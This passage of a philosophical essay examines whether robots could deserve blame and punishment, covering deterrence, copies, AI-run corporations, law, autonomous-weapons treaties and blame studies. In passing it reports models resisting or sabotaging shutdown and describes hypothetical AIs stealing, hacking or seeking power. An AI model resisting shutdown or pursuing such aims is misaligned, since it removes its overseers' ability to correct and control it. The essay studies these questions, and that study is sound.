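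This contrast fits adults well but small children less well. Parents teach a two-year-old to share long before the child can assess any argument for sharing, and babies love their mothers without being persuaded to. Babies also need goals before they can learn, and hunger, curiosity and a liking for attention seem to provide them. We do not choose these drives, as Petersen said of hunger, and most of us could not get rid of them if we tried.

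Hakli and Mäkelä have to decide whether it matters that somebody designed the robot's values. Following Mele, they say that values can be compelled even if no agent is behind them. But then hunger and curiosity are compelled too, and humans are in the same position as robots. If instead only deliberate design undermines autonomy, then human values don't undermine it, but neither do any values that a robot picked up without anyone intending it. If Wang and colleagues are right, current models already have some values of this kind.

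Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people have many values besides their basic drives and can give up some of them. That is true, but it makes the difference between people and robots a matter of degree. The size of that difference would depend on how much of a robot's character was fixed at the start and whether the robot could change the rest.

Their description of reward functions also fits current language models poorly. Developers use a reward function to adjust the model during training, but the finished model usually doesn't contain it or use it. The model keeps the tendencies that training produced, which may differ from what the developers were rewarding. A robot of this kind wouldn't necessarily try to maximise a score, just as a child praised for tidiness doesn't necessarily become a tidy adult.

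### Later learning and self-revision

Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story about a boy who takes on the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable and questions the army's aims and his own. He goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine this happening to a robot.

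A robot aircraft that engineers trained to value victory might, after many missions, notice how often its bombs killed people who were no threat, and conclude that the war was wrong. It would be strange to say this conclusion belonged to the engineers, who had hoped for the opposite. Hakli and Mäkelä could trace it to something the engineers put in the robot, perhaps a slight concern for human life. But the mercenary's change of heart presumably also began with something he did not choose, such as an ability to feel for his victims.

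Self-revision has a limit, though. When Beth reflects on her new values, she approves of them, because she judges them by the standards that the brainwashers gave her. A robot that could rewrite its own program could change far more about itself than any human can, but it would still use its existing values to decide what to change. If the engineers had made victory its only standard, it would keep that standard however often it reviewed it. So besides the ability to revise its values, a robot needs some values that could give it a reason to, such as a concern for the truth or for other people.

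Time also seems to matter. If Beth neglected her friends the week after the brainwashing, most of us would blame the dean. But suppose she steals a student's ideas twenty years later so that she can publish more. The dean gave her a love of philosophical work, but he did not make her dishonest, and she has had twenty years to notice what her ambition does to other people. She still seems responsible for the theft, even though she would never have committed it without the brainwashing.

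The same distinction applies to the aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers. If its engineers made it unable to let anything outweigh victory, it could no more have spared the soldiers than Beth could have gone home early in her first week, and the engineers are to blame. But suppose it also cared about human life, had seen enough of war to question what it was doing, and could have held its fire. Its engineers would still have given it the wish to win, but that would excuse it no more than a pilot would be excused because his father had raised him to hate the enemy.

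## Whether punishment could work on a machine, and what the law says

Even if a robot deserved blame for bombing the prisoners, the army would have to decide what punishing it would achieve. People can easily confine or reform a machine without punishing it, just as a mechanic can make a faulty lift safe by taking it out of service and repairing it. Condemnation may matter to the victims' families, as Cogley thinks, but a court could condemn the bombing without doing anything to the robot.

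Deterrence is different because it works through the robot's own decisions. The robot has to learn of a threat and conclude that the forbidden act is not worth the risk. If it does, the threat can prevent crimes that the robot's engineers never thought of. The robot must have something to lose, though it need not suffer, and the penalty must fall on the robot that committed the crime.

### How large the penalty must be

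Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. A robot that wants a telescope could get 10 units closer to having one by stealing army fuel and selling it. There is a one-in-five chance that the army will catch it and impose a fine that sets it back by L units. Assume that it keeps the proceeds either way and cares only about its average progress. In units of progress, the theft is then worth

10 − L/5

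to the robot. It will refrain only if this is negative, so the fine must set it back by more than 50 units, which is five times what it stands to gain. With a fine of 30, it would still come out 4 units ahead on average.

To deter theft, the penalty must be larger than the gain divided by the chance that the army catches the thief. If a theft gained the robot 10 units and it hid its tracks so well that the army caught only one theft in twenty, the fine would have to exceed 200 units. The army might not be able to take that much. If everything the robot has and could still achieve is worth 40 units to it, destroying it takes away only 40. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the average loss is 8, so the robot still gains by stealing. The army would have to catch more than one theft in four to deter it.

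These units measure loss by the robot's own standards, not in dollars. A robot with no use for money loses nothing when the army fines it, however large the fine. It may also be hard to find out what a robot would mind losing. Asking it might not be enough, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly.

Copying the robot can also weaken the deterrent. Suppose the army threatens to destroy the robot, which would then lose 60 units of future progress. At a one-in-five risk, the average loss is 12 units, enough to deter the theft. But if a copy would carry on the project and achieve 90% as much, the loss to the robot's goal is only 6 units, or 1.2 on average, which is too little to deter the theft.

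This assumes that the robot only wants the telescope to exist. If it wants to be the one that builds the telescope, a copy's success would not satisfy it. Philosophers call this kind of goal indexical. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and is not satisfied when a friend climbs it.

There is a little evidence about how current models treat their copies. Arbel and his co-authors cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 early runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. These models may have seen a surviving copy as partly making up for their own loss. They might also have been responding to a dramatic sentence like those that often come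 before resistance in fiction.

A threat of punishment could deter a robot that had no idea why theft was wrong, so deterring a robot would not show that it was guilty when it stole.

### Which robot to punish

Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. Suppose instead that both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty did, and the only way to deter them is to punish both. So whom to punish depends on how the twins' goals are connected, not just on which twin misbehaved.

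With AI it is harder to tell where one agent ends and another begins. A single model may run as thousands of instances at once, and these can create more instances, work with other companies' models and disappear when the job is done. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, doubts that the law has a useful target for punishment. If it punishes one instance, the user can open a new chat and commit the same crime again. If it punishes the whole model, it also punishes "innocent" instances. Giving each agent an official identity number doesn't help if the user can get another.

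Even a robot with a body may be hard to identify. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) imagine that a robot accused of a crime might reply that it is an exact copy of the culprit, or that its software has since been updated.

Engineers who find a fault in one machine normally fix every copy. St Amant and his colleagues think that if robots were moral agents, fixing every copy would amount to blaming some of them for what they would have done. They give the example of a driver who habitually rolls through a stop sign and one day injures a child. The driver's neighbours drive the same way, but it seems unreasonable to blame them for the injury. The comparison is good, but fixing every copy need not involve blame, just as a carmaker can recall every car with bad brakes without blaming the cars.

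The newer version is a harder case. Suppose the aircraft bombs the prisoners on Monday, and by Friday the army has retrained it so thoroughly that it would never do such a thing again. Punishing it would not improve its conduct. The punishment might deter other robots, but only if they care what happens to their own retrained successors. A person who reforms still did the deed, and courts still punish such people. However, retraining might replace so much of the robot's character that it would be hard to say whether it was still the same agent.

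Backups make it hard to punish a robot in a way that is both deserved and a deterrent. Suppose the army destroys the aircraft and restores it from a copy made on Sunday, before it decided to bomb anyone. It is hard to see how the restored robot could be guilty of that decision, yet it has all the goals that the guilty robot had on Sunday. A robot that expects this treatment risks losing only a few days of memories. To make destruction a serious threat, the army would also have to delete the backup, which has done no wrong.

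If the guilty robot instead made ten copies of itself on Tuesday, each would remember planning the bombing and have an equal claim to be the robot that did it. Punishing one would be arbitrary, but punishing all ten would multiply the penalty for a single crime.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari describes a weapon system spread across a network, in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a third device fires. The parts that do each job may change with the circumstances. If such a network killed the prisoners, there might be no single machine to put on trial.

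### A company run by AIs

To avoid these puzzles, Arbel and his co-authors propose that the law penalise an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, instead of the AI itself. Humans would own the A-corp and AIs would run it. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they were.

A managing AI would hold a secret digital key and use it to give other AIs limited permissions. It might let one inspect a computer network without changing anything, and let another spend up to $100. Every act would carry a digital signature, so investigators could trace it to the A-corp without working out how many AIs took part. The law would treat any act with a valid signature as the A-corp's own.

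This would give victims a human owner to pursue, although the owner would normally be liable only for what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity and think it is not enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, a law that could punish only Wal-Mart would be perverse, because the employee was in the best position to prevent the killings. Similarly, the owners of an AI often cannot predict or monitor everything it does.

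They therefore also want "thick" identity, which means sorting AIs into lasting units that each have a consistent set of goals. They expect A-corps to do this sorting themselves. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and it would get these through its A-corp. It would have reason to share control of it only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might spend the money on something else. A-corps that chose their members badly would tend to run out of money and disappear.

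The proposal would help with the problem of copies. If the robot that steals fuel shares an account with its copy, a large enough fine would leave neither able to pay for the telescope. The proposal would help less if the copy had its own account. Arbel and his co-authors expect the cost of registration to discourage AIs from creating A-corps needlessly. They also want the law to require AI agents to show their credentials and businesses to check them.

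In reply to the objection that they treat machines as human, they write, "We do not ultimately claim that AIs want to achieve goals". They also don't claim that AIs fear failure or get satisfaction from success, only that AIs behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results. Their argument also doesn't require AIs to be conscious or to matter morally, so an A-corp could be liable for a theft even if nothing inside it was a moral agent.

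It is less clear that the penalty would affect the AIs. If the army owned the A-corp that ran its aircraft, a fine would take the army's money. The aircraft would lose only if it had hoped to use some of that money itself. Arbel and his co-authors accept that an owner might withdraw all the profits rather than let an AI spend them on its own goals, but think some owners would find it worthwhile to pay their AIs a kind of salary. Unlike the robot that is saving for a telescope, a robot with no salary might have no reason to care whether its A-corp went bankrupt, unless bankruptcy also cut off the computing power it needed for its mission.

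Krook agrees that A-corps would make it easier to hold someone accountable, and that a fine could bankrupt a whole group of AIs. But Krook says the idea has "some holes", without specifying them, and concludes that the law must still consider making users liable.

Krook also objects more broadly that AI agents have no bodies and no concept of freedom, and compares them to psychopaths, who supposedly cannot be punished because they feel no guilt or shame. This goes too far, because a court can imprison psychopaths, who will probably hate it and may fear prison even if they never feel guilty. Krook's point that a user can replace a punished instance with a new one is much stronger. It applies less well to a human-level robot with a body and years of experience, provided that nobody has kept a backup.

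### Whether a court could convict an AI

Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a mental illness, broke into royal grounds in England with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told an AI companion called Sarai that this was his purpose, and it had replied, "That's very wise." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since even slight encouragement can be enough. But the law treats a chatbot as software or property, with no capacity for a guilty mind.

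Krook considers five ways in which an AI agent might organise a crime, for instance by hiring people online who don't know what they are part of. For each, Krook asks whether the user, the developer, the hired person and the AI would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, nine are no, and ten depend on matters such as what the person knew or intended. Each no applies to only one party, so someone else may still be liable for the same crime. But in some cases, such as a crime that emerges from many AI agents working together, there may be nobody to convict.

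The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that criminal law could apply to AI directly, and he adapted the penalties, with deletion in place of execution and a period out of use in place of prison. Since a guilty mind need not include any emotion, as Dennett noted, a system that took in the facts and acted for a purpose could meet the definition of most crimes. But small children can also take in facts and act for a purpose, and if the law excuses them because they don't understand right and wrong well enough, a court would also have to ask whether the robot does.

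In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch weighed the benefits and drawbacks of punishing AI and found the case for it stronger than critics usually acknowledge. A conviction could express condemnation on behalf of the victims. The risk of losing a valuable system could also make developers and owners more careful. But they thought modest changes to the law governing people could achieve much of this with fewer drawbacks. One drawback they feared was that punishing AI might lead people to give it rights as well. However, people would already owe rights to a human-level robot that they could wrong, so this objection would not apply to it.

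The philosopher Peter Asaro doubts that punishing robots would serve the usual purposes. One can damage a robot's body or lock it up, but these penalties work on people because people dislike pain, want to move about freely and fear death, and a robot may not. Punishing one robot would also deter another only if the second could see that its own choice resembled the one that was punished. These are good reasons to doubt that punishment would deter a simple robot, but they are weaker for a human-level robot with lasting goals. Such a robot could want to avoid destruction without fearing it, because it could not pursue its goals if it were destroyed.

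Writers who favour AI liability usually compare AI to companies. Jurists once complained that a corporation had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", but in 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railway company's criminal conviction.

The comparison with companies fails on the requirement of a guilty mind. Krook explains that British courts find a company's intention in the senior people who represent its "controlling mind and will", so the intention is really a human's. If a robot chose to bomb prisoners against its commander's wishes, there would be no human intention to attribute to it. The court would have to find the intention in the robot itself, which convicting a company has never required. In another way the robot is a better candidate for conviction, because it might understand for itself why the killing was wrong, while a company understands only through its staff.

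### What governments have agreed about weapons

The UN's talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles on these weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) kept this rule in a draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025). Under the draft, the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". States would have to use such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and investigate incidents that might break the law.

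The draft also recommends that a weapon not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, even by learning. This would limit how an army could use a human-level robot. A robot that could reconsider its goals and refuse to fight would be closer to a moral agent, but harder to keep within such a rule.

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly similarly stressed the role of humans in the use of force as a way to ensure responsibility. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the draft's rule on accountability, but added that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over the weapons. This is close to Sparrow's worry that the commander would have to answer for a choice the aircraft made.

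On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus, with a set of elements for a future agreement. Like the Pentagon's definition, the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do without an operator, not by whether it understands right and wrong.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a stricter rule in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not create a serious risk of breaking the law, including by killing soldiers who were surrendering. The ban would rule out Sparrow's aircraft whether or not the aircraft could be guilty.

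In November the treaty's members met in Geneva and failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), delegates replaced the word "negotiate" with "elaborate" in the early hours of the last night. The experts will now draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The main legal dispute is whether the existing laws of war are enough, not whether machines should be held responsible for what they do.

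Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024. In 2017, the European Parliament had suggested, in a recommendation that was not law, that some robots might become "electronic persons" liable for damage. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions partly through software, which Arbel and colleagues regard as a step towards A-corps.

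### Legal status and moral agency

These rules do not show whether a robot could be a moral agent. Utah's ban also covers plants, bodies of water and the weather, so it clearly doesn't rest on a study of what robots can understand. A legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties of its own, and legislators can have many reasons for granting or refusing that status. European courts once tried pigs and hanged them, but this didn't make the pigs guilty. American slave states classed enslaved people as property, and they were moral agents all the same. (The same states prosecuted them for crimes.)

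The UN principle on accountability is likewise a rule about what people may do. It bars commanders from escaping responsibility by blaming the machine, but it does not rule out that someone could build a machine that was also responsible.

The rule still doesn't remove Sparrow's difficulty. Governments can require an officer to answer for what the aircraft did, but neither a treaty nor signing a "blank check" can make a careful officer deserve the blame.

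## Whether people blame robots as they blame humans

Although no court can yet convict a robot, many people blame machines to some degree, usually less than they would blame a human. Sparrow thought most of us are reluctant to accept the idea of a morally responsible machine. Researchers have since tested this, in one case with his own example of the surrendering soldiers.

### A robot that cheated

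In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie showed them round a room, chatted with them, and then judged a game in which they could win $20 by finding seven items in a short time. The researchers made the game easy enough that everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that each student had found only five.

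Many students argued with the robot, Robovie. According to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), some accused it of lying or cheating, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists the interview questions, which included how accountable Robovie, a human and a vending machine would each be on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody held the vending machine accountable at all, most held the human fully accountable, and Robovie came in between.

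Robovie did not deserve blame, because an experimenter in another room was controlling it, though 71% of the students thought it was acting on its own. The experiment shows how readily people blame a robot that talks to them and treats them unfairly.

### Drone strikes and surrendering soldiers

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues had people read about a more serious decision, in which an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot had to choose whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching it would endanger a child, but cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. Of those who read about the AI, 72% were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51% of those who read about the drone. So Sparrow was right about many people, at least when the machine was a drone. Those willing to judge the machines applied the same norms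 to them as to the pilot.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's case on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods. The others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were. The researchers asked about causal responsibility before moral responsibility to discourage people from confusing the two.

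People thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held Woods more morally responsible than EMEX2, by a large margin of about 0.9 standard deviations. But they still held EMEX2 responsible to some degree. Its average rating was above the middle of the scale overall and close to the middle in Japan, where it was lowest.

But people held the general more responsible when he had sent EMEX2 than when he had sent Woods, by about 0.65 standard deviations. The average rating for pilot and general together hardly differed between the two versions. It is as if people had a fixed amount of blame for the massacre and moved some of it from the pilot to the general when the pilot was a robot. This is what Sparrow feared, since the general had ordered an attack on a factory and was being blamed for EMEX2's choice to bomb the soldiers.

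Kneer and Christen regard blaming EMEX2 as a mistake, because they think it is uncontroversial that holding such systems morally responsible makes no sense. That claim is controversial, since Cogley and Semler both argue that some possible machines would be responsible. The participants had also read that EMEX2 could make its own decisions, so they may have been judging the imaginary machine as described rather than misunderstanding real ones.

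### Whether intelligence, freedom and feeling make a difference

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an earlier study that compared how much people blamed five kinds of being for breaking various norms. An AI in a human body received more blame than an "akratic" human, one who acts against their own better judgement. An advanced robot received less than either, but its rating was still close to the middle of the scale, so people evidently don't reserve blame for humans.

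In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI decided for itself. In their stories, an AI stole money by hacking into bank accounts. Sometimes a human user told it to hack the accounts, and sometimes the user told it only to make money and it chose to hack. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. About 160 people took part in each experiment. The table shows how much participants blamed whoever did the hacking, from 0 to 100.

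| Who did the hacking | Told to hack accounts | Told only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47 | 74 |
| Human | 87 | 94 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose to commit the crime than when it was ordered to, but they blamed the human about as much either way. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because people think a human can refuse an order and an AI can't.

In a third version, the AI decided to seek power without being told to, and stole the money for that purpose. People blamed it no more (73) than when it had chosen only the means. They seem to have cared mainly about whether the AI chose to do the harmful act, whereas Sparrow's argument from goals gives great weight to whether a robot has purposes beyond its job. But they were rating blame, and Sparrow's argument concerns punishment, where the robot's wants matter more.

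People also don't seem to require that a machine can feel before they blame it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI had caused harm by accident, for example by deleting a company's data. Of those who passed an attention check, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI itself. The jurors also rated how far the AI systems they used every day could plan and control themselves, and how far those systems could feel pain and pleasure. Two-thirds gave the lowest answer to both questions about feeling. Neither rating correlated more than weakly (about 0.1) with how much fault a juror assigned to the AI. This is only indirect evidence about a human-level robot, since the researchers did not vary whether the AI in the story could feel, and they had trained the jurors to look for carelessness, which is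 not the same as guilt.

Other research suggests that people are much more willing to blame machines than to worry about wronging them. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* cites a study by Pauketat and Anthis in which people placed AI and robots further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees and murderers. Many people apparently see nothing odd in the idea that a machine can be guilty but cannot be wronged. Cogley and Semler describe robots without feelings in roughly this way, but Sparrow thinks the idea makes no sense.

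### Wanting to punish a machine without expecting it to work

Blaming a machine is easier than saying what should happen to it. Lima and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans a story about a harmful act in medicine or war. The one who did it was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either under supervision or completely autonomous. On four-point scales, which the averages below treat as running from 0 to 3, participants rated the offender as follows:

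| | AI or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserving of punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants held autonomous offenders slightly more responsible than supervised ones and wanted to punish them slightly more. Autonomy made as much difference for humans as for machines, but far less difference than whether the offender was human.

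The participants who read about a machine also rated what punishing it would achieve, on a scale where zero was neutral. On average they doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or give it what it deserved (−0.89), though they thought the machine could learn from what it had done (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), and a court could hardly fine a machine that owned nothing. Many still wanted some punishment. Participants wanted it more if they expected it to deter, but how much they wanted it was unrelated to whether they expected the machine to reform, so they did not simply want the machine repaired.

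Lima and colleagues call this a conflict, but they asked only about reform, deterrence and retribution. Someone might think punishing a robot would achieve none of these and still want a public declaration that the killing was wrong, another traditional purpose of punishment. The participants may also have been less eager to punish than the word "urge" suggests, since their average was slightly below the scale's midpoint.

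People's actions in the moment can differ from what they say on reflection. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave people an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

### The retribution gap

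In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that robots would leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserved it. He called this a "retribution gap". As Kneer and Christen set it out, the argument is roughly:

1. Robots will sometimes cause harm for which neither they nor any human can justly be held responsible.
2. When an agent causes harm, people want to hold someone responsible and punish them.
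3. So people will sometimes look for someone who deserves punishment when there is no such person.

The responsibility gap concerns only what people deserve, while the retribution gap also requires that people want retribution. Danaher's main worry is that people who find the robot an unsatisfying target may scapegoat a programmer or officer who took every reasonable precaution. If their wish for punishment keeps going unmet, they may also lose trust in the law. Danaher, who thinks retribution is the right response to wrongdoing, adds that the gap could give opponents of retribution an opportunity to challenge it. Cogley replies that this might be good.

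Kneer and Christen note that the psychological evidence for the second premise, that humans are naturally retributive, is mixed. But their results fit Danaher's prediction about scapegoats, since people blamed the general more when the pilot was a machine.

Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly where blame goes when the machine can't take it. After their jurors had divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself, the researchers told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript began with the same percentages and ended with very different ones:

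| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror, afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror, afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror transferred the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, so each of their shares rose a little. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, although nothing about the case had changed.

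In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. Much of this was like the second juror's adjustment and need not be unfair. But in 27%, the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share, so the scapegoat may be one of them rather than a general or a programmer. Since victims who are partly at fault usually receive less compensation, some would in effect have received less because of the machine's mistake. The study had no comparison group that simply divided the fault twice, so some of these changes may have happened only because people reconsidered.

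In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2019), Kraaijeveld argues that when a robot has done harm and there is no clear candidate for blame, people should resist the wish for retribution, because their retributive intuitions cannot justify punishing anyone. He compares these intuitions to implicit biases, which we can take responsibility for even though we did not choose them. This is good advice for a judge, but the prisoners' families may find it hard to follow.

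### Whether punishing the robot would satisfy anyone

Cogley thinks people may not need a human scapegoat, because they would accept punishing the robot. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, he cites research by the psychologists Kurt Gray, Daniel Wegner and others, who found that people judge minds by how far a being can think and act, and how far it can feel. People tend to see robots as able to act but not to feel, and they judge whether someone deserves punishment largely by the ability to think and act. From this and the evidence about Robovie, Cogley concludes that engineers could build robots that people would be satisfied to punish, and that these robots would only need to seem to have moral abilities.

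The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The students held Robovie accountable for a lost prize, but they could do so without thinking it deserved punishment, and the study did not test whether punishing it would have pleased them. Lima and colleagues did ask about punishment, and their participants doubted that punishment would satisfy the demand for retribution.

If Cogley is right, there is also a new danger, which Danaher warned about, that manufacturers and owners could exploit people's readiness to blame robots in order to escape blame themselves. Ungless and colleagues cite the example of Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from wrong information its chatbot had given a customer, but lost the case. An army might have more success with a robot that could apologise on television. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated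 a task to a machine found it easier to evade punishment than those who delegated it to a human. The reverse happened to General Smith, so it is hard to predict whether commanders would gain or lose.

Ungless and colleagues describe a possible "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain dissatisfied whether a court punishes the AI or a human in its place. Christina Mulligan argues that victims can't simply choose to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. But punishing the AI may not satisfy them either, because people don't necessarily think switching a machine off harms it. Ungless and colleagues found very little research on what the public would accept as punishment. To settle the matter, researchers would have to study people whom a machine had seriously harmed, and compare those who saw it destroyed with those who saw, for example, a general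 resign. The experiments described here asked mostly about imaginary victims, and the real victims in the Robovie experiment had lost only $20.

### From being blamed to deserving blame

These findings matter most to philosophers who think that being responsible partly consists in how others treat you. On one reading of Strawson, being responsible means having a place in our practice of resenting and forgiving, and Coeckelbergh would assign virtual responsibility according to how a robot appears to us. For these philosophers, the students who quarrelled with Robovie are better evidence than questionnaire ratings. But an argument over a prize is only a small part of the practice. Kahn's interviewers also asked the students whether they could forgive Robovie, and whether it could be their friend or their enemy. A robot would have to matter to people in these ways too, and over a long time,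 before it had anything like a human's place among them.

For everyone else, the findings show what people believe about robots, not whether those beliefs are correct. When European courts were hanging pigs, a survey might have found strong support for the verdicts, but that support would not have made the pigs any guiltier.

Sparrow can say the same about EMEX2. The experiments count against his remark that we typically baulk at blaming machines, but his argument depends on whether such blame makes sense on reflection, and people often hold views they would give up if they thought them through. His opponents can't dismiss the surveys so easily, because they appeal to intuitions too, as Semler does in asking whether we would hold a zombie responsible. Neither side can use the fact that people blame machines less than humans, because that could also be a mistake. If a human-level robot understood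 that hacking the accounts was wrong and was as free to refuse as a person, it would deserve as much blame, and people who excused it because it was only following orders would be too lenient.
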